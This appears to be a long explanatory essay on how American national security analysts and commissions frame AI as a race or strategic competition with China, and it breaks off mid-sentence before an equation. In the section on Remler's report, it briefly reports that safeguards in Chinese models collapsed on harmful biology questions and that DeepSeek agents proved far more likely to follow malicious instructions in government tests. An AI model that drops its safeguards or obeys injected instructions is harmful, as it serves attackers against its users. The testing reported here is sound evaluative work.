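# How national security analysts and think tanks frame artificial intelligence as strategic competition with China

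## Who the analysts are and how they came to AI

Since about 2017, analysts at defence-oriented research centres and on government commissions in Washington have described artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a contest between the United States and China. Those who use this competition frame judge an AI policy first by whether it leaves the United States further ahead of China or closer to losing its lead. They usually treat AI as part of strategic competition, a long rivalry between states for relative power, short of war and with no fixed end point.

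The analysts are former officials, military officers, political scientists, China specialists and technologists. Most work outside government and have no authority to make policy. They write reports, brief officials, testify to Congress and talk to journalists, and some of them later take government posts. What they write depends a good deal on the kind of institution that employs them, because that determines who chooses their research questions and who reads their work first.

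### Think tanks, contract researchers and commissions

A think tank is a private organisation, usually a non-profit, that studies public policy and tries to influence it. It doesn't need a government request to begin a study. An analyst typically proposes a question, and the think tank finds a foundation, company or agency to pay for the research. The analyst then reads public documents, interviews officials and engineers, and perhaps holds a workshop before colleagues and outside readers comment on a draft. Much of the effort after that goes into promotion. In September 2026, ahead of a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), bundled three long reports on AI and China with an online debate, several short commentaries and staff remarks to reporters. A congressional aide who never opens the reports may still see their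 conclusions in the other material.

Federally funded research and development centers are a special class of contract research organisation, run by contractors and supported by US government agencies. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that the agency signs a contract of up to five years, which it can renew repeatedly, and may show the centre's staff sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, the centre must work objectively and independently, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the agency, and never use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

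Twelve agencies sponsored 41 such centres in February 2026. Most are laboratories, but ten are "study and analysis" centres, which provide advice and do most of the work on AI strategy. According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, the department's offices request far more of this work each year than the permitted staff time allows. A Pentagon sponsor must also approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. Analysts at these centres may be free to reach unwelcome conclusions, but these limits give them much less freedom to choose their questions.

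The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary panel that Congress creates to give advice or organise a commemoration, and then report back. Members of Congress appoint some or all of the commissioners. Congress set up 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. A policy commission may hold hearings, take briefings and make field visits, and it usually ends with a report of non-binding recommendations. Legislators gain expertise, publicity and bipartisan backing that makes awkward conclusions easier to accept. Critics say that commissions let politicians avoid blame for hard choices, that commissioners are unelected, and that Congress often ignores the work it has funded.

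Congress does not create every commission. A think tank set up the one behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), although Senator Todd Young was an honorary co-chair.

### The main American bodies

RAND, a non-profit that grew out of a 1940s air force research project, is both a contract researcher and a think tank. It runs three research centres for the Pentagon (one each for the Army, the Air Force and the defence secretary's office) and one for the Department of Homeland Security. It also publishes work funded by private donors, some of it on AI.

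The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, is a large Washington think tank that covers all of foreign and defence policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is younger and smaller, and its technology staff regularly write about Chinese models and chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the intelligence agencies. Its staff translate Chinese policy documents and compile data on research, talent and supply chains, and people with differing views on China cite their work.

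The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a membership organisation in New York that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs* and convenes task forces of former officials and executives. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a conservative, free-market think tank whose defence scholars tend to favour a hard line on China.

Some of the better-informed doubters work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Brookings Institution, which are both more than a century old and have broader agendas. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie holds that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for meeting economic and social goals five years out. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point to a House committee in 2026. Chan wrote in *Written Testimony* that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to human-level AI. But Chan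 thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

### The turn of 2017

Most of these institutions had spent decades on nuclear weapons, alliances or terrorism before writing much about AI. They came to the subject largely through the Pentagon. From 2014 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, promoted a plan to offset Chinese and Russian military gains with autonomous systems and machine learning. At that stage AI was a means of keeping a military advantage, and in 2017 it became a field of competition in its own right.

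In July of that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In its National Security Strategy that December, the first Trump administration named China and Russia as challengers to American power and announced the return of great-power competition. A month later the Pentagon issued a defence strategy that ranked rivalry between states above terrorism.

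The Chinese plan covered AI for industry and public services as well as defence, while the American strategy was about China and gave AI only a few lines. Analysts in Washington linked the two subjects. According to Transformer's critical history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, CSIS and the consultancy Booz Allen put their names to a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race. The history attributes a larger role to technology companies than to think tanks, because executives soon found the Chinese threat useful in opposing regulation at home. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was warning that talk of an "AI arms race" had spread in public debate.

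### The AI commission and its private successor

Congress took up the new concern in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act. According to the preface to the commission's *Final Report*, the act required the commissioners to consider national competitiveness and the means to sustain a technological advantage, along with research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nunes Appoints Safra Catz to Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2018) described the purpose more bluntly, as reviewing advances in AI "in order to maximize U.S. competitiveness", and also mentioned ethical issues. The commission's report is good evidence of how its members thought the United States should compete, but because competition was part of their assignment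 before they met, it is weaker evidence that competition was the right way to look at AI.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had fifteen members. Congressional committees appointed twelve of them and cabinet secretaries appointed three, according to the commission's published list. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work was vice chair. Inside Defense reported at the time that Schmidt was already advising the Pentagon on AI as chairman of its Defense Innovation Board. Among the other members, Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories. All three companies sell computing services to the government. The rest included a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a university president, a venture capitalist and Matheny.

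The commission worked for two years before it delivered its final report. Bajraktari acknowledges in *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff and gave it classified and unclassified briefings. The commissioners sent Congress an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports that November and in October 2020, and Congress wrote several of their proposals into law before the final report was released. They also held five public sessions, about fifteen hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. They submitted the final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its sixteen chapters came with "blueprints" that included draft bills and executive orders, so that a sympathetic legislator could copy the text.

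The central message was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also called the contest one of values and cited Chinese surveillance as a warning. Later writers also use their argument for haste. Schmidt and Work conceded that much remained unknown about the power and limits of AI, but they borrowed Henry Kissinger's point that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough. They concluded that the big decisions had to be made now. The argument works only if delay does more harm than a mistaken commitment, which Schmidt and Work assume more than they demonstrate.

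Schmidt and Work asked for a White House technology council to set strategy, $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment", and a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve to supply the government with technical staff. The full report also included proposals on chips and the armed forces.

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. That same month, the Special Competitive Studies Project opened with private funding, again led by Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. Its founders modeled it on a 1956 Rockefeller project on American strategy in the Cold War. The AI Now Institute treats the project as a seamless continuation of the commission, with the same leaders and stated goals. That seems right about the people and purpose, but the project, as a private non-profit, does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission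 did, as a federal advisory committee, and it released more than 2,500 pages in response.

### The US-China commission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is older and, as a standing body, more durable. The Commission's *Fact Sheet* records that Congress created it on 30 October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. Its *About Us* page says that the party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of its twelve members for renewable two-year terms. The members hold public hearings, while a permanent staff writes papers and gives congressional offices confidential help with legislation. Li (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*, reported that the Commission's July 2026 trip to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou was its first such mission since 2019, so the annual reports from 2020 to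 2025 drew on no such trips.

AI has become a top priority for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose remit began with trade. In November 2024, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, MeriTalk reported. *Two Loops* (2026), the commission's working paper on Chinese open models, begins its introduction by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a full chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from wafer to weights", meaning from the silicon to the finished model. The report makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

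### Compute, export controls and AGI

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, and for the most advanced models this step usually needs the most compute. The typical chip is the graphics processing unit, which performs many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Security analysts like compute as a measure because chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop them at a border more easily than it can ideas.

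An export control is a legal rule that bans the sale of specified goods, software or services to foreign buyers or requires a license for it. Controls on AI chips need a technical test for which chips are restricted. American regulators use measures such as "total processing performance", which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains as a combination of a chip's speed and the size of the data it can handle in each operation. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

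Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though writers set the threshold differently. The US-China commission's 2024 report described systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar than matching a typical worker. The meaning of a claim that one country is close to AGI therefore depends on the analyst's threshold. The commission's glossary for Congress, last updated in October 2026, defines dozens of terms, including "AI slop", but not AGI.

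### What framing means

In a widely used 1993 definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent in a way that suggests what the problem is, what causes it and how to fix it. Every account of a large subject is selective, so a frame can be perfectly accurate. It has its effect by making some proposals easier to make than others.

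The same facts about facial recognition can lead to opposite policies, depending on how the problem is framed. If the problem is that companies collect people's faces without permission, the natural remedy is a consent rule. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on such technology would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors. In his framing, the problem is falling behind China, the cause is regulation, and the remedy is less regulation.

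Analysts inside the security world also reframe the issue. In *Red Lines*, a 2026 report, Daniel Remler of CNAS argues that policymakers should stop thinking in terms of a relative "AI race" and instead measure the absolute danger of Chinese systems by examining their capabilities, design and security flaws. Remler still treats China as the threat, but under this approach a Chinese model that could help someone attack a power grid would warrant a response even if every American model were better.

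## Race, arms race and strategic competition: three different claims

The "AI race" that Remler wants policymakers to stop talking about is one of three common descriptions of the contest with China, and American officials switch between them freely. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China trails substantially and the United States wants to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Unlike Burgum's remark, Bessent's would fit a contest that never ends and has little to do with weapons.

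### What each term claims

A race is a contest with a finish line, where whoever arrives first gets most of the benefit. Anyone who calls AI a race is therefore making two factual claims: that some identifiable achievement ends the contest, and that whoever comes second gets little. If both are true, speed matters more than almost anything else, and a month of safety testing is a mistake if it means losing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reasoned this way in an order on military AI quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a system does and what people want from it.

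In an arms race, rivals build up weapons largely in response to each other. This can go on for decades without a finish line. If China would have built the same drones whatever the Pentagon did, the two countries' drone programs are not an arms race. A government in an arms race can match its rival's forces or negotiate limits on both sides' forces. Either way, it needs to know what the rival has, so intelligence and inspection become central.

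Strategic competition never formally ends, so no single breakthrough settles it, and a country that falls behind can recover. A government therefore needs staying power and shouldn't exhaust its budget, its allies or its voters' patience for a quick gain. The claim that countries are in strategic competition is the hardest of the three to disprove, because almost any policy on schools, ports or power lines can count as part of the competition.

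The same policy can look sensible or foolish depending on which term is used. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, describes the reasoning that the sales would earn money and entrench American technical standards without endangering the American edge. That reasoning is at least coherent if the two countries are in a long competition. If they are in a race, the sales look foolish because the chips help China, and if they are in an arms race, the judgment depends on whether the chips end up serving the Chinese military.

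### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The US-China commission's call for a new Manhattan Project is the clearest case of race thinking. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, gives the programme's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommends multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders ahead of others.

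Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it to Axios (2025), arguing that the United States had to move first and noting that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. When Axios asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His reply addressed who should own AGI, but not whether any owner could control it. Kuiken had also urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. If the case for haste rests on that assumption, evidence about China's actual progress cannot weaken it.

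The Apollo program had an obvious finish line. The atomic bomb is a less clear-cut precedent, because the United States built it first in 1945 but, after the Soviet test of 1949 ended its monopoly, spent four decades in an arms race. AGI would be a vaguer finish line than either. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, remarks on the Brookings podcast that no memo will announce its arrival, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Chan also testified to Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

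The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, have lasted for decades. They attribute this to huge investment and to manufacturing know-how that nobody can copy from a paper.

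The strongest argument that the race has a finish line is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, this would happen without human help. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would give a durable lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. The size of a lead also depends on how capability grows. Suppose that both countries follow the same path and China is six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, China always has half the American level, while the absolute gap keeps growing. If each country instead gains a fixed amount every six months, the gap stays the same size and shrinks as a share of the American level.

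But even a permanent two-to-one advantage wouldn't end the contest unless the leader used it to stop the follower. Writing about military AI in general, Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research or frightening it into submission. Advocates of a race to AGI seldom say which of these they have in mind.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since moved towards the language of long competition. In 2025, it asked Congress to strengthen the export-control bureau's ability "to manage strategic competition with China" (Breaking Defense, 2025). In a March 2026 working paper, it traced a Chinese advantage to the data generated by factories using AI, and warned that successful controls on training chips might not prevent that advantage. Radio Free Asia's selection of AI proposals from the commission's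 November 2026 report includes two that would not speed up the development of AGI: independent security reviews for Chinese models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China don't take manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

### Three kinds of arms race

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a University of Chicago thesis published in June 2026, divides arms races by what the rivals are accumulating or defending. In a latent arms race, they compete for the resources behind military power, such as chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent. In a conventional one, they accumulate forces ready for use. In an existential one, each side presents the competition as necessary for the survival of the nation or regime.

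The author uses historical cases to link each type of race to a different outcome. Conventional races can end in anything from escalation to stalemate, existential races can even encourage cooperation, and latent races are the most closely associated with paths to war. In the author's view, competition over AI has features of all three but is mainly latent.

The latent category stretches the ordinary meaning of "arms race" considerably. Any strategic competition involves talent and industrial capacity, and rivals can accumulate both without building weapons. But the same chips can serve a hospital or a missile designer, so analysts who count only finished weapons may notice an AI build-up late. The finding about existential races is more surprising, because talk of national survival sounds like the most dangerous kind. Cold War history offers some support for the finding. Within a year of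 the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The thesis also calls the "arms race" label "a performative act" that helps bring about the rivalry it is meant to explain. If so, officials who use the label are making policy as well as describing it.

### One race or five

Another response to the finish-line problem is to identify more than one race. Kahl and RAND's Jim Mitre count at least five in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which summarises their longer essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

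| Race | Problem for the United States | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, with AGI as the prize | Chinese models are only months behind, and theft or weaker federal research could cost the lead | Compute, energy and talent for AI companies; export controls; tighter security at laboratories |
| To bring AI into national security agencies | Slow procurement and late access to new models | Joint development with AI companies |
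| To bring AI into the economy | China leads in industrial robots; job losses could cause instability | Tax credits for industrial AI; retraining and stronger unemployment benefits |
| To build the world's AI infrastructure | American investment favours rich partners and leaves poorer countries to China | Government-backed finance for emerging markets |
| To the bottom | Both countries are tempted to cut corners on safety | Crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China |

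Only the contest for AGI is a race in the strict sense, and Kahl and Mitre suspect that even there the first-mover advantage may not be decisive. Getting AI into agencies, factories and foreign markets is diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention, and it has no endpoint. Both countries should want to stop the race to the bottom. Still, the list is useful because it shows conflicts between goals that are hidden when the competition is described as a single race. For instance, pouring compute into AGI may increase the temptation to skimp on safety. Kahl and Mitre offer no rule for deciding which goal should take priority.

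The vocabulary has shifted quickly, even in Kahl's own titles. Kahl published *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* as Trump returned to office, and *The Myth of the AI Race* a year later. By then Kahl thought the most likely outcome was an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, in which American companies lead in the most advanced services and China leads in cheaper models and in AI for machines and factories.

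Michael Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, who both worked on AI at the Pentagon, also argue in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race* that winning depends on deploying the best technology as well as developing it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), which CNAS republished in part, gives the reasoning at more length. It argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project, an arms race or a moonshot point to the wrong goal, because AI is a long effort across a whole society and the main rewards go to countries that close the gap between invention and widespread use. Its recommendations therefore focus on education, training and institutions. The article prefers the image of a marathon to that of a 100-metre dash, although a marathon also implies a finish line.

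### Danger instead of position

Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) argues for absolute measures on the grounds that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

Remler's framework has three domains: kinetic, which covers physical force and cyberattacks; cognitive, which covers what people believe and perceive; and economic-technological. Each domain includes one type of risk from the Chinese state's own use of AI and another from the spread of Chinese models abroad, making six in all. In the kinetic domain, the state can modernise its forces with AI, while hostile governments and armed groups can download capable Chinese models. In the cognitive domain, the state gains tools for censorship and influence campaigns, while models used abroad carry party views and create openings for espionage. In the economic-technological domain, the risks are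 Chinese industrial dominance and leverage over countries that come to depend on Chinese AI.

Remler then assesses seven leading Chinese developers from public tests and reports. (The summary counts Baidu among the seven, the main text ByteDance.) Among the findings, from data up to April 2026:

- Chinese models could help with individual stages of a cyberattack but needed human guidance for complex ones. Remler expected them to pass that threshold during 2026.
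- They were good enough for some military planning and intelligence analysis, but immature for wider military use.
- When developers moved to models that reason at length, safeguards collapsed. On one set of harmful biology questions, Tencent's models went from refusing 98 percent to refusing 6 percent. Refusals recovered after public tests exposed the drop.
- In Chinese-language tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's score for repeating party positions rose from 9.3 to 25.7 percent between two versions released four months apart.
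- The same centre found DeepSeek agents 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Most of Remler's six recommendations aim to gather more information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published three assessments, all late. The Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would convene allies every month.

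Remler's standard is less absolute than it sounds, because "twelve times more likely" is a comparison with American systems, which Remler says serve as a yardstick because independent tests of Chinese ones are scarce. An absolute standard needs a level at which a system becomes unacceptable. Remler sketches rough levels for cyberattack, but American models score higher on that test and would reach any such level first. *Red Lines* replies that the most serious risks come from the party-state behind the Chinese models, which is a judgment about the party-state more than about the models. The policy advice is also partly about relative position, since Remler writes that the most effective measures "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI".

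Congress has begun to mix the two approaches. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations address both danger ("Know What Is Running") and position ("Build the American Alternative").

### Sliding between the terms

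Many writers switch between these claims within a single text. The US-China commission did so in its ten main recommendations of 2024. The first calls for a crash programme to reach AGI, and the fourth proposes a permanent-sounding task force on export controls "in light of the long-term importance of U.S.-China technology competition". These recommendations rest on different forecasts, though readers may not notice because they appear on the same list. The task force hardly matters if AGI will soon settle the contest, while a long contest means the crash programme needs a justification other than getting there first.

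Advertisers switch between these terms more quickly. Transformer describes a full-page notice that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration. The headline said that America must win "the AI War", and a code beneath it led to a letter with a five-point plan to win the race. The talk of war raises alarm, but the plan proposes only the kind of measures a government takes in peacetime to help an industry.

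Critics also confuse a race with an arms race. Arbel and Tokson title one part of their argument "The Descriptive Failure of the AI Arms Race Concept", but most of what follows shows that AI has no finish line, and an arms race doesn't need one. They then warn that each country's investment can look like a threat to the other and prompt it to invest more, which is very nearly the definition of an arms race. Their case against calling the competition a race is strong, but it doesn't rule out an arms race, and their interest in international agreements on military AI makes most sense if there is an arms race to limit.

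Historical comparisons can also hide a switch from one claim to another. A 2023 Foreign Affairs article about winning the AI race draws on the Industrial Revolution, which made coal, steel and oil the basis of military power, and on the Second World War, when Allied factories at their peak built more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis. Those gains took more than a century. Britain had industrialised first, but by the 1940s the United States produced the largest share of the Allied output, so the example is better evidence that industrial capacity matters than that speed does.

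## The argument for putting the contest with China first

Few writers on either side of this debate set out the whole case for ranking the contest with China above the other aims of AI policy. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever has it large military and economic advantages.
2. China's leaders seek those advantages and would use them against American interests.
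3. Being ahead brings a benefit that lasts.
4. Governments can change who is ahead.
5. So AI policy should put the lead first.

The lead is the distance between American and Chinese AI, which analysts measure in time, capability, compute or adoption. The fullest recent defence of the premises is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter limits on them, so the paper is advocacy as well as analysis. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, and so avoids the weakest version of the argument.

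### Power from AI

The strongest military evidence for premise 1 comes from cyberattack. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could exploit the same flaws. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. The company also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so an advantage in AI would spread to other technologies with military uses.

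Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that AI will affect national power but doubts that it matters much who builds the best model. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and depend on other inventions for their full effect. In *China vs. USA*, a 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, he points out that electricity took four decades after the first dynamo to raise American productivity, because the gains depended on complementary inventions such as the steam turbine. On this theory, which country grows stronger depends on how well each spreads the technology through its economy, and the country that invents it may not benefit most.

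Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy. Ding credits the winners' broad base of trained engineers more than their best scientists.

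In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) applied the idea to China. Ding split the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking of countries, into those for invention and those for diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. American firms adopted cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018. The United States also had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

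These figures mostly date from 2017 to 2021, and some of what they describe has changed. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but two years later Kahl and Mitre counted them as a Chinese strength. Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models trailed by years, but Anthropic now describes the American lead as "at least several months".

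Other scholars question the theory itself in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a response from Ding. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that a lag of decades is longer than any politician will plan for. Ding answers that researchers can spot such technologies early by counting how many kinds of patent refer to them, and that a scholar's job is to find out how technology changes national power, even if governments struggle to act on the answer. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case, because it can replicate itself and so drive its own diffusion. Ding doesn't address this question, which is the most important one for AI.

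Ding's Senate testimony also limits the theory to economic growth, and Ding accepts that analysts may be right to look first at invention when they assess military power. A program that finds flaws in software can be useful without forty years of factory reorganisation. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for cyberattack but less so for drone swarms, which also need aircraft, radio links and trained crews. Ding also notes that the first military to field a new system may be slow to spread it through its own units. Premise 1 therefore holds on a fast timetable for some military uses and a slow one for economic growth, and the slow one gives little reason to hurry.

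### What China's leaders want

The evidence against premise 2 begins with Chinese planning documents. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to bring AI into ordinary industries to support a slowing economy and make up for an ageing population. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, describes adoption targets of 70 percent and later 90 percent in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, refers to AGI but commits China only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, a view very close to Ding's.

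Sheehan thinks the AI+ Initiative continues the practical view of AI that the party held six years earlier. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, goes further and calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

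They also cite spending. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose chief executive has spoken of pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Graylin estimates that the United States spends more than $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50 billion to $80 billion. But a company may spend little because it doesn't want AGI or because it can't afford to pursue it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital to bet everything on compute. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, although it could do so with the chips China already has, and that is a better sign of its priorities than spending.

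Hawks cite China's own plans, statements and laws. *China's AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition* (2025), a brief from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the 2017 plan's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition". The same plan called for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". Under the brief's interpretation, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires technology companies to cooperate with the military and the security services.

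Procurement records are firmer evidence than speeches because they show what the armed forces have chosen to buy. CSET examined 119 AI contracts that the Chinese army, navy and air force awarded between April and November 2020. About 38 percent were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, and about 17 percent were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has more recently deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

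Both groups can be right. A government that thinks of AI as the new electricity will want its army to use AI too, and the contracts are for practical tools, as Sheehan's reading would lead us to expect. The planning documents are good evidence against the claim that Beijing is racing the United States to AGI, but they do little to weaken premise 2, which is only that China's leaders want military and economic power from AI.

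The second half of the premise is a prediction that China would use its advantages against American interests. The best support for it is China's record of hacking American companies and government agencies. Hawks also point to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. That surveillance is strong evidence of how the party might use AI on people it already rules, but weaker evidence of what it would do to a rival with nuclear weapons.

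China's aims may also have changed. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes how provincial and city governments used to shape much of the country's AI policy and often cared more about local growth than defence. Beijing wanted China to produce 70 percent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but it produced only around 30 percent in 2024. From 2022 central planners took tighter control of chips and computing, in part because the United States had cut off supplies. If Bartley is right, premise 2 is truer now than it was in 2017, partly because of American policy.

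### How long an advantage lasts

Ding's theory directly challenges premise 3. If the gains from AI arrive over decades, a few months' lead in the best models is worth very little. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a marathon of adoption. Followers can also copy the leader, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

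People who believe that a lead of months could be decisive have something like recursive self-improvement in mind. Anthropic describes a loop in which a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, which get more out of its chips. As AI models take over the research, each new model speeds up the search for the next. Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster, and that China reaches this point six months after the United States. In those six months, American laboratories would make five years of progress at the old pace. The resulting gap in capability might be enough to defeat China's cyber defences or make its weapons obsolete.

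There is dispute over how close the loop is to running without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that "we are not there yet" on the full form. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks an early form has begun. He wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

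Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes self-improvement as a spectrum and says the full form is not yet possible but may be near. Rhodium puts Anthropic and many China hawks on one side of the argument and Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026, on the other. Huang regarded self-improvement as one more step in normal development. Nvidia, like Anthropic, has money at stake, since it wants to sell chips to China.

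Graylin objects that intelligence does not produce knowledge on its own. Even a brilliant system has to run experiments and get data from the world, which takes time. This argument is strong for drugs, materials and most weapons, but weaker for AI research, where many experiments are computations that a faster researcher with enough chips can run sooner.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, uses a mathematical model to ask when a head start becomes permanent. The model has a leader and a follower. In slightly simplified form, its main equation is:

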